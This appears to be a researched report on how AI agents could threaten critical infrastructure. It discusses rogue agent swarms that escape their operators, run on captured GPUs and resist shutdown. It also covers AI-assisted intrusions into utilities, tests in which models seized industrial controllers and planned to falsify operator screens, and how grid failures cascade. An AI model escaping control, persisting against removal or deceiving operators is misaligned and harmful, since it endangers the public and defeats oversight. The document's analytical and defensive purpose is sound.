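**A rogue agent must survive efforts to remove it.** Its original operator would try to regain control or shut it down, and many other people would also try to stop it. Some malware has had a kill switch, including WannaCry, which was slowed by one. In 2023, somebody used another to shut down Mozi, a large botnet of household devices. A rogue agent would last only if it had no working kill switch or its maker refused to use the switch.

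Large botnets have stayed active for years despite police action in several countries, which suggests the third condition is achievable. But people ran those botnets, replacing lost machines, fixing faults and paying the bills. A rogue population of agents would have to do all of that itself while also meeting the other two conditions.

The March 2026 report also describes a milder outcome, in which rogue agents become the "roaches of the internet". They take over badly protected computers while companies and police keep removing them, so their numbers stay roughly stable, with a reproduction number around 1. People already live with spam and ordinary botnets that persist in this way. The agents may not manage even this if there is little spare computing for them to take or if other agents compete for it.

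Two developments could upset that balance. If AI systems learned to improve themselves while running, using few resources, a rogue population might improve faster than its pursuers. A government might also protect a rogue population in return for money or intelligence, although it would risk the agents turning on it. The March 2026 report describes both developments as speculative, but warns that agents could become hard to remove soon after they are able to support themselves.

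### Amodei's warning

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Hugging Face agents a "fanatically devoted collective" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He worried that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would grow as AI became more powerful.

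The warning applies only if the future swarm is much more capable than the one at Hugging Face and no better behaved. Amodei used it to argue that AI companies should slow down and spend the extra time on safety. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours that the companies need to pace their work, though the statement it quotes doesn't repeat the forecast about a botnet. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Amodei gave few details of how a takeover would happen, and that the Hugging Face agents came from a hacking test with their safety filters switched off.

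Vishal Misra of Columbia University was one of several computer scientists who responded in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* He stressed the internet's diversity. It is a network of networks with no central switch to seize, and its millions of routers come from different makers and run different software. Its designers built it to survive the loss of any part.

Diversity among machines is a very good defence against a program with one method of attack, but a weaker one against a program that devises a method for each machine. Guan and colleagues' network deliberately mixed Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. The CrowdStrike outage also showed that the internet is less diverse than a count of its routers suggests. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers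 to have a global effect. Misra is probably right that nobody could control the whole internet, but disabling a large part of what people use it for would be much easier.

John Thickstun of Cornell University said a takeover would require enormous numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce and subject to export restrictions. He thought AI agents would need human help to get many more of them. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas said the same shortage limits criminals, who would need dedicated computing power for a long time before the danger became real.

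The strongest objection seems to be that an AI swarm needs somewhere to run its models. An ordinary botnet can run on hijacked cameras and home routers, which cost its owner almost nothing, but a swarm also needs computing power for its models. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that agents using a commercial model depend on a company that can cut them off, while agents using an open-weight model have to find their own computing power. Lee called this a leash that defenders have never had on a botnet.

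Guan and colleagues showed that agents can escape their operators' control, because their worm ran its model on captured GPUs without paying for computing. But the worm used a small model against weaknesses that researchers had planted. Most machines on the internet can't run even that model, and the ones that can run a leading model are concentrated in data centres whose owners watch them fairly closely. A swarm could get around this by having a few powerful machines direct many weak ones, as the worm did, but the weak machines would then depend on the few that defenders most want to find.

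Moshe Vardi of Rice University said that an AI attack doesn't have to reach the whole internet to be a disaster. NotPetya ran for only a few days and did over $10 billion of damage without taking control of much. Reaching the "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage that Amodei estimates would take at least twenty attacks of that size, or one that hit a more widely used supplier and was harder to clean up. His damage estimate is therefore more plausible than the takeover he describes.

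### Evidence that would decide between them

The two sides disagree mostly about quantities that researchers could measure, such as the reproduction number of an AI worm on a realistic network with competent defenders. Amodei's concern would look much more serious if that number stayed above 1 when defenders removed copies within a day, while the critics would have the stronger case if ordinary separation between networks brought it well below 1. Guan and colleagues' experiment is a good start, but the planted weaknesses probably made spreading easier than it would be at a well-run company. But they also left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect, and the strongest models now available are far more capable than one that fits on a single GPU.

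Another is how much computing agents could capture, and how long they could keep it. Criminals already hijack servers to mine cryptocurrency, so cloud companies should know how many machines they lose this way and how quickly they get them back. If owners usually recover a hijacked AI server within hours, a swarm would have to keep capturing new ones just to stay the same size. If many go unnoticed for months, Thickstun's objection is much weaker. Each year, smaller models can do what only the largest could do before, so more machines become worth stealing.

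Crawley and Tanaka suggest measuring the effect of group size by running gradually larger populations of agents in closed environments and checking how their hacking ability grows. If a thousand agents were little better than a hundred, there would be no threshold to worry about. They add that companies would have to repeat the test for each new generation of models, since the threshold may be lower for more skilled agents. Tests lasting weeks would also help show whether agents left alone keep to one aim, since an afternoon is too short to tell.

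On present evidence, a takeover of the whole internet by September 2027 seems unlikely, mainly because it would need so much computing power. An AI-driven worm that does as much damage as NotPetya seems considerably more likely. This wouldn't require a rogue agent, only a state or criminal group that released a worm and misjudged how far it would spread. Vardi's greatest worry is an industrial disaster caused by an AI out of control. Whether that could happen depends on what an agent can do to machinery once it has reached a company's computers.

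## From a hacked computer to physical damage

An attacking agent that gets into Harrow Valley Electric's billing system can steal customers' data or lock the company's files, but the lights stay on. To break equipment, it usually has to overcome four more obstacles:

- It must cross from the office network into the control system, for example through an engineer's workstation.
- It must understand the process. A PLC's memory is mostly numbers, and an outsider can't easily tell which one opens a circuit breaker and which one starts a fan.
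- It must get past the devices that protect the machinery, such as relays that trip a breaker when they sense a fault.
- It must hide what it is doing from the operators, who could otherwise stop the machinery or run it by hand.

An attacker who only wants a blackout often needs only the first two, because opening breakers cuts the power immediately. Damaging a turbine or transformer tends to take longer and set off protective devices.

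### What earlier attacks broke

Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, overcame all four obstacles. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It sabotaged the fast-spinning centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. The plant's control system had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on USB sticks or contractors' computers. It interfered only with Siemens PLCs that ran a particular arrangement of machinery, so it did little harm to the many other computers it infected. At Natanz it occasionally drove the centrifuges too fast or too slow while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

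Iran removed about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, judged that Stuxnet had probably broken many of them. Iran replaced them within months and went on enriching uranium. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the Financial Times, reported that the attack had required years of preparation and a physical replica of the centrifuge systems.

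In the Aurora test of March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed that commands alone could wreck a large generator. They took control of the relay that protected a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator, then disconnected the generator from the grid and reconnected it when the two were out of step. Each reconnection wrenched the machine, which threw off parts and was beyond repair in about three minutes, including pauses to check the damage. But the researchers knew the generator thoroughly, and nobody was trying to stop them. Utilities can also install hardware that blocks this kind of reconnection.

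On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. A later US indictment identified them as Russian military officers. They had got into the office networks with phishing emails at least six months earlier, and had stolen the passwords engineers used for remote access. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, puts the preparation at a year and a half and the strike at 30 minutes. The hackers opened breakers through the operators' own software, wiped computers, and ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations.

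Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power in one to six hours. The control centres were still not fully working more than two months later.

In December 2016 the same group attacked a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut the city's electricity use by about a fifth for roughly an hour. This time, malware called Industroyer sent the commands to the breakers itself. Engineers again restored power by hand.

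Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the hackers had wanted much more than a short blackout. Industroyer also contained a component for disabling protective relays, so engineers who hurriedly reconnected the power could have damaged equipment that the relays no longer protected. A coding error apparently stopped this component from working. If Slowik is right, restoring power manually, as engineers had done to end the 2015 blackout, would have triggered the damage in 2016 had the component worked.

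A mistake also seems to have exposed the people behind Triton, malware that reached the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. The safety system shut the plant down, and investigators then found the intrusion.

Manual operation helped in Ukraine because the breakers still worked and the companies had crews who knew how to close them. A more automated utility with fewer field staff would take longer to restore power, and no crew can restore it by hand through a broken transformer.

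All of these attackers were skilled and well funded, and most spent months or years preparing for a few hours of disruption. This suggests physical damage is hard to achieve. AI could make it easier mainly by shortening the preparation.

### AI in attacks on real utilities

Hackers were using AI to learn about industrial equipment by 2025. Help Net Security's *The energy sector is ground zero for global cyber activity* (2025) describes a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology study, which notes that CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to Iran, had used GPT models to research programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The study found few explicit reports of AI-related attacks on the energy sector, though victims may not report every attack.

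In the most detailed case, between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data. OpenAI has since banned the accounts involved, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack* reports.

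The attacker asked Claude to explore the utility's office network but told it nothing about industrial systems. Claude found a server that passed data between the office and the control system, identified it as a gateway to the water equipment and rated it an important target. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran an automated login attack. Every attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control system.

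Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, including a 17,000-line program written by Claude, and found only well-known techniques. It also says it has not seen real attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. Both findings are fairly credible, because Dragos sells monitoring for control systems and would gain from exaggerating the threat. Its advice that utilities need monitoring as well as firewalls serves its business, but is probably right.

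The attacker had shown no knowledge of industrial equipment or earlier interest in it. A criminal who breaks into a utility for its customer data might never notice a gateway server, or understand what it was for. Claude identified this one within hours of the attacker entering the office network. With AI help, more intruders are therefore likely to find the first of the four obstacles, even if a reasonably good password can stop them there, as it did in Monterrey.

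NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026) warns that attackers are targeting programmable logic controllers (PLCs) with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a PLC's memory and instructions. The attackers look for PLCs that anyone can reach from the internet, especially those with outdated software or default passwords. The agencies think the attackers are studying their targets and refining their tools to cause disruption later. The agencies list equipment damage as a possible result but don't report any.

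The S7 family includes the models that Stuxnet attacked. The five agencies say AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write a working attack script for such controllers. But an attacker whose script can change a PLC's memory still needs to know which change would break a pump. Siemens, quoted in Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, says the advisory describes no new vulnerabilities, so owners who take their PLCs off the internet and set proper passwords should be much safer. The advisory doesn't name the attackers. TechInformed contrasts this with an April advisory that blamed Iran-affiliated hackers for attacks on another maker's PLCs.

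### The attack on Minnesota's water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers targeted the control systems of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The effects were mostly mild. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, the attackers shut down the controls of the well and treatment plant. For a few hours the city had only the water in its tower and asked residents to use as little as possible, according to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026).

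Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 people, lost communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, but crews ran the system by hand. The Hacker News (2026) reports that South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept their services running, although Maple Plain declared a local emergency. For most of the 30 systems, "affected" meant only that investigators had found malicious activity.

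The attackers reached so many systems at once because the systems shared a weakness. Braham's mayor told The Bond Buyer that investigators had identified two internet ports, or entry points, and that "anyone who was on those ports got hit". This was a small-scale common-mode failure, so the attackers did not need an agent that could devise a separate attack for each town.

Investigators have not shown that the attackers used AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible, but this does not establish whether AI was used. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) mentions the August warning about AI-generated scripts alongside the water attacks because the same kind of device played a key role in both.

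Over about six months, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. As of mid-October, nobody had publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In December, Sabin's *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (2026) reported that researchers had found evidence of Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure. This makes it more plausible that AI was involved in Minnesota, but doesn't establish it.

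### AI on simulated plants and real controllers

AISI has a cyber range for this kind of attack called Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026 because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI learned little about the model's ability to attack the industrial part. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had become the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Like AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower was small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network.

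In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a much larger study of planning. It put ten models through 16,980 tests, which Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. The targets included water treatment and electricity distribution. These are the shares of workable plans:

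| Models | Workable plans |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best non-US open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The high scores measure only part of what a real attack requires. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that Frenos told each model about the target, the access it already had, the actions available and the goal. The model had to put the actions in a working order, and a simulator checked the result. A real attacker spends much of the preparation finding this information. Some plans also left out necessary steps or assumed privileges the attacker didn't have, and on a real network either mistake could stop the attack or expose it.

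Frenos sells security to the kind of companies that its study would worry. It also withheld the models' names, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or work out why three frontier models did so much worse than the others. Those three may have been less capable or refused more often. On the other hand, Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas says in Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) that the set-up was fairly simple and that better tools could have raised the scores.

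Tests by Booz Allen, an American consulting company that also sells cybersecurity, address some of these doubts. The company built a small factory network in Virginia with real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm, and told frontier models only which ranges of network addresses to examine. Help Net Security reports that the models achieved all eight of the company's attack goals. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

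The models also made progress on the later obstacles. One noticed a protective relay repeatedly trying to connect to a device that never responded, and worked out how to impersonate that device. Another found a single server with open connections to 14 pieces of industrial equipment, including every PLC it had identified. It recognized that it could send them real commands and at the same time "make the operator screens lie", which is roughly what Stuxnet did.

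Some local protections worked temporarily. One controller initially refused a command to stop, and in one run an equipment setting blocked a motor from starting remotely. The models often found another way, mostly by using default passwords and the equipment's normal commands. The test rules required a person to approve any physical action, and the models moved the robotic arm without breaking it. Robotic arms and motor drives lack the layers of protection around a large power station, so the result is better evidence that models can reach machinery than that they can destroy it.

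In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. A defence that waits an hour for a manager's approval would be too slow, but letting an agent disconnect controllers without approval could stop the plant.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses first. Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says this took far less time than usual. A utility still has to fix what it finds, which may mean waiting for the next planned shutdown.

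### Smaller than imagined, worse than most realise

Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, thinks the danger is worse than most people realise, but smaller than they like to imagine. In an interview reported by Antena 3, he says hackers can now use language models to read industrial equipment manuals and study past accidents. This helps them with the second obstacle, understanding the process, which used to take rare expertise and months of expensive planning. He adds that many control systems have weak protection because they used to be so hard to attack.

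The evidence so far supports both parts of his view. No public case shows an AI agent destroying industrial machinery, and the attempt in Monterrey got no further than a login page. But the Minnesota attackers disrupted real utilities by exploiting basic weaknesses, and the Booz Allen tests suggest that models can already do much of the work that follows a break-in. If poor security was tolerable only because few people knew how to exploit it, utilities may not have time to improve it before many more people are able to exploit it.

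Attackers with less expertise may also do harm they didn't intend. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic or commands, so even a failed attack might interrupt a plant's operations, as Infobae notes. An agent that tries hundreds of commands to see what works would be more dangerous on a plant's network than on an office network. A state that wanted only to spy on a foreign waterworks could accidentally stop its pumps.

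Hackers can cause some physical damage without a sophisticated attack on a power station. In a recent French case, hackers manipulated supermarkets' refrigeration systems to spoil food and start fires, according to Yeni Şafak.

### Hours without service, or years without equipment

The attacks on Ukraine, Minnesota and the British power plant interrupted service for an hour to four days. Such interruptions can be dangerous, especially for hospitals, but the equipment survives. An attack that destroys hard-to-replace equipment could cause an outage lasting months or longer, which is much closer to structural damage.

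Large transformers are the usual example of equipment that is slow to replace. They change the voltage of electricity as it moves from power stations to long-distance lines and on to cities. The biggest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build many of them to order for one site. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, and at 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. The International Energy Agency reported waits of up to four years for large transformers in early 2025. Buyers of large gas turbines also face waits of several years.

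These waiting times are for ordinary orders and overstate how long customers would go without power. A grid can often route electricity around a lost transformer, utilities keep and share spares, and a government could move emergency orders to the front of the queue. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The grid's operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, and the owner repaired the substation in 27 days.

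Spares help much less if many utilities need them in the same week. Suppose twenty utilities, including Harrow Valley, share 12 spare transformers that fit their substations. If an attack destroys three transformers at Harrow Valley, nine spares are left after those are replaced. If it destroys three at each of ten utilities, 30 are lost and 18 have no replacement, perhaps for more than two years. Agents could let one state prepare that many attacks at once, but the state would still have to defeat the protection on 30 transformers, and no cyberattack is publicly known to have destroyed a large transformer.

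The loss of many small devices seems more likely. The Ukrainian control centres took so long to recover because the hackers had ruined communication equipment, as the Viasat attackers later ruined customers' modems. An agent that can write to a PLC may be able to disable it permanently without understanding the process the PLC controls, so the attacker could avoid the hardest of the four obstacles.

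A PLC is quicker to replace than a transformer, but somebody has to install each new controller, load the right instructions and test it. If an attack ruined 2,000 controllers across a region and 20 engineers could each restore two a day, the work would take 50 working days, assuming replacements were in stock and the utilities had clean copies of the instructions. Until then, crews would have to run the affected substations and pumps by hand. Plymouth's crews did this for about two days, but few utilities have enough trained people to keep it up for ten weeks.

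## How failures cascade from one infrastructure to another

If Harrow Valley's crews had to run substations by hand for ten weeks, the trouble would soon reach organisations that no attacker had touched. Failures spread in three ways:

- **Overload:** when one part fails, its work shifts to the parts that remain, and some of them can't carry it.
- **Dependence:** a service fails because it needs another one. Water pumps, phone masts and filling stations need electricity, while power plants need phones and fuel.
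- **Common-mode failure:** many systems fail together because of something they share, as with CrowdStrike's faulty update.

A common-mode failure, in which one fault disables several systems, can start many cascades at once, though it isn't strictly a cascade itself because none of the failures causes the next. It also disables the neighbouring companies that would normally help. Suppose Harrow Valley and a company that can lend it power each fail on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If half of each company's failures come from a defending agent they share, and each of those failures disables both companies, they fail together about every five and a half years.

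### Overload on four power lines

Suppose four lines bring 600 megawatts (MW) into Harrow Valley, and each carries a quarter of it. They can safely carry 250, 225, 210 and 190 MW. If a line carries too much, a relay "trips" it, meaning that it disconnects the line automatically. One day the largest line fails:

| Event | Lines left | Load on each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 4 | 150 MW | All within capacity |
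| 250 MW line fails | 3 | 200 MW | 190 MW line trips |
| 190 MW line trips | 2 | 300 MW | Both remaining lines trip |

The whole area loses power, although the three lines left after the first failure could carry 625 MW between them, because the load didn't divide in a way that kept each line within its capacity. In a real grid the shares are unequal and depend on the lines' electrical properties, but the same thing can happen.

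The company could have prevented this by cutting off 60 MW of demand, or about 50,000 homes. Each remaining line would then have carried 180 MW, and the other 450,000 homes would have kept their power. Engineers call this load shedding, and it works only if a person or an automatic device acts before the second line trips.

### The North American blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the control room alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working without the operators noticing. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) attributes the failure to a bug in software with four million lines of code. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the blackout that followed.

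At 14:41 the main alarm server failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the operators, whose alarms were still frozen.

Three major power lines failed between 15:05 and 15:41. They were carrying only 44, 88 and 93 percent of their rated loads, but each had touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Their power shifted to other lines, and smaller ones began to trip. Neighbouring grid operators phoned with warnings, but FirstEnergy's staff saw no alarms and didn't recognise the emergency.

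At 16:05:57 a fourth major line tripped while carrying more than 120 percent of its rating, because its relay responded to the heavy flow as if it were a short circuit. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States were without power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

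The Task Force found that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped could have averted the blackout. Those 1,500 MW were 2.4 percent of the demand eventually lost. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to do this, and its operators didn't know they needed to cut demand.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the organisation that oversees the grid's reliability, blames the people and organisations whose decisions let a failed alarm program and a tree lead to a blackout, rather than the program or the tree. That is fair, since better tree-trimming alone would have kept the three lines in service. But because the alarms failed, people lost most of an hour in which they could still have acted. An attacking agent that silenced a utility's alarms would break nothing, but it could let ordinary faults grow into a regional blackout.

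### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Spain and Portugal had no such hour in their blackout of 28 April 2025, which began with voltage that was too high. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power keeps the voltage down. Many Spanish generators were absorbing it, but they were set to disconnect if the voltage rose too far, to prevent damage. Each generator that disconnected therefore pushed the voltage higher for the rest. The failure spread much as an overload does, except that the remaining generators faced extra voltage rather than extra load.

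ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

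The three early losses totaled 2,010 MW. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that about 31,500 MW of demand was eventually lost, roughly sixteen times as much.

Automatic load shedding started in both countries but couldn't stop the collapse. Engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, and cutting off customers reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Spain also had equipment for absorbing reactive power, but operators had to switch it on by hand. About 58 percent of it was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

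The blackout left 60 million people without power, according to *Obsolete electricity grid triggered blackout in Portugal and Spain, experts reveal* (Pacheco, 2025). Portugal's transmission grid was restored at 00:22 that night, according to Power Peak Digest. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had every substation live by 04:00 and 99.95 percent of demand restored by 07:00, eighteen and a half hours after the collapse. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack, The Sun Malaysia reported.

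The Task Force on the 2003 blackout wrote that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started, and the 24-second collapse in Spain supports this. An AI agent's speed would therefore make little difference during the collapse itself. It would matter more in the hours before, when operators can still prevent a cascade, and in the hours or days of recovery.

### When one service needs another

The Iberian blackout also cut phone and internet connections and halted public transport, DW reports. Services like these rarely all fail as soon as the power goes out, because many have some reserve. Suppose that around Harrow Valley the phone masts have batteries for four hours, the water towers hold a day's supply and the hospital has diesel for two days. A three-hour blackout would interrupt none of them. After twelve hours the phone masts would be down, and after three days the hospital would need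 a fuel delivery from a depot whose pumps need electricity.

Some systems also depend on each other. Harrow Valley's engineers need phones to coordinate the restart, so a restart that takes longer than four hours becomes even slower. This is why the length of a blackout matters so much, and why damage to equipment such as transformers, which can take two years or more to replace, is so worrying.

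One system can also depend on another mainly because a manager judges that it does. On 7 May 2021 an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer. The company's pipeline runs for 5,500 miles and carried almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, told the US Senate that the attack had hit the office network, and that staff shut down the pipeline to keep the malware from reaching the control system. BlueDot Impact instead describes the ransomware as an attack on the pipeline's computerised equipment.

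They made that decision and closed the whole pipeline in just over an hour. The pipeline stayed closed until 12 May, and deliveries took several more days to return to normal. Meanwhile, thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel, partly because worried drivers rushed to fill up. The company paid a ransom of $4.4 million.

Shutting down was reasonable because the operators didn't know how far the intruders had got, but it let criminals who had never accessed the pumps stop a major fuel supply for five days. A defending agent with the authority to isolate systems could make the same choice within seconds.

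### Two networks that depend on each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, calculated exactly how much worse mutual dependence makes failures in an idealised pair of networks. The work appeared in *Nature* the following year. One network could be power stations and the other the computers that control them. Each power station depends on one particular computer, which in turn depends on that station.

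Within each network, links join the nodes at random, with an average of *k* links per node. A node works only if it belongs to its network's core, the one large connected group, and its partner in the other network also works. When some nodes are removed at random from the first network, their partners in the second fail, which cuts other nodes off from the second network's core. Those nodes' partners in the first network then fail, and so on until the failures stop or nothing is left.

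Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and *S* the share that end up in the core. For one network alone,

*S* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kS*))

The bracket is the chance that a node has at least one link to the core. In the coupled pair, the node's partner needs such a link as well, so the bracket appears twice:

*S* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kS*))²

A single network has a core as long as *p* is above 1/*k*. For the pair, writing *x* for *kS* and rearranging gives *kp* = *x* ÷ (1 − e^(−*x*))². The right-hand side is never smaller than 2.4554, a value it reaches at *x* = 1.2564, so the pair has a core only if *p* is at least 2.4554/*k*. This agrees with the result that Buldyrev and colleagues derive by a longer route. (Their abstract has 2.445, which appears to be a misprint.)

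With four links per node, the single network collapses when *p* falls to 0.25, after losing 75 percent of its nodes. The pair collapses at 0.614, after losing 38.6 percent. Solving the two equations for other amounts of damage gives:

| Nodes removed at the start | Core left, single network | Core left, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 39% | 54% | None |
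| 70% | 9% | None |
| 75% | None | None |

The pair also fails much more suddenly. The single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing, but the pair still has 31 percent of its nodes working just before the threshold and loses them all just after it. Operators who judged the danger by how much was still running would get little warning.

Hubs, meaning nodes with very many links, make a single network more robust against random failures. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs make a coupled pair of networks more fragile, when the average number of links stays the same. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it, and a network with a few hubs must have more nodes with few links to keep the same average.

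Nobody should read 39 percent as a forecast for a real country, because real infrastructure breaks most of the model's assumptions:

- Many sites have batteries, generators or a second supplier, so they don't fail at once with their partner. *Multilayer Networks* (2013), a review of the field, describes a version in which some nodes need no partner. It also mentions later work suggesting that for some networks coupling may make the collapse less steep.
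- Power lines and phone cables follow geography. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023) therefore studies networks in which a node can depend only on others within a limited distance.
- A town cut off from the main grid may keep its lights on if it has its own power plant. In the model it fails immediately.
- The model's links have no capacity, so they can't overload as the lines in Ohio did.
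- The initial damage is random, while an attacker would choose its targets.

The first and third points make the model too pessimistic, and the last two make it too optimistic. In real systems, as in the model, testing a power grid and a phone network separately will probably overestimate how much damage the two can survive together.

### What agents could add

Grid operators plan for the loss of any single important part, such as a power station or a major line, and aim to be ready for another loss within 30 minutes. Just before the first major line failed in 2003, the grid around Ohio could have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 parts. But an attacker with access to many sites doesn't have to wait 30 minutes between attacks. 800 parts can form about 320,000 pairs and 85 million sets of three. At one second per simulation, checking every set of three would take a single computer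 almost three years. Planners can shorten this by using many computers and skipping harmless combinations, but they have to avoid skipping a dangerous one.

The choice of target matters even on a tiny network. If the 190 MW line into Harrow Valley fails first, the other three carry 200 MW each and no other line fails. If any of the three larger lines fails first, the whole area loses power. An attacker who picks a line at random has a one in four chance of hitting the 190 MW line and achieving almost nothing, but could avoid that mistake by reading the company's planning files. Agents are good at reading large numbers of stolen files, though defenders can search the same files first. Agents could also wait for a day when the grid was already under strain.

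An attacker could also strike again during recovery. After a total collapse, engineers start a few power stations that can start without outside power, build small islands of working grid around them and then join the islands together. These islands are easily destabilized. Power Peak Digest reports that some of the first restoration attempts in April 2025 failed even without an attack.

Suppose a restart takes *T* hours if nothing goes wrong, and an attack sends the engineers back to the beginning every *m* hours on average, at random moments. The average time to finish is

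*m* × (e^(*T*/*m*) − 1)

If a restart takes 12 hours, one attack every 12 hours on average raises the average restart time to about 21 hours. One every four hours raises it to 76 hours, by which time phone batteries and hospital fuel would be running out. The delay grows much faster than the number of attacks because frequent attacks rarely leave engineers the 12 uninterrupted hours they need.

This calculation assumes that the attacker always has another way into the network. If it has three hidden footholds and each works only once, it can delay a 12-hour restart by at most 36 hours. Engineers can also disconnect the compromised control system and switch equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine. To keep attacking, agents would therefore have to find new routes into the network while defenders were searching it, which is harder than using access prepared months earlier.

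No public case shows a full campaign of this kind, but the Ukrainian attacks contained parts of one. In 2015 the hackers also flooded a power company's call centre with fake calls and cut the backup power to some control-centre equipment, which made recovery harder. If Joe Slowik's reading of the 2016 attack is right, the attackers meant the worst damage to happen when engineers restored the power.

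### What researchers know about AI and cascades

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviews research on advanced AI and critical infrastructure. It describes several ways AI could make cascades worse. If utilities use the same AI model, one compromise of that model could affect them all. A corrupted demand forecast could lead to wrong instructions for power stations, then to tripped relays and an outage across several systems. Two automated protection systems could amplify a disturbance by reacting to each other.

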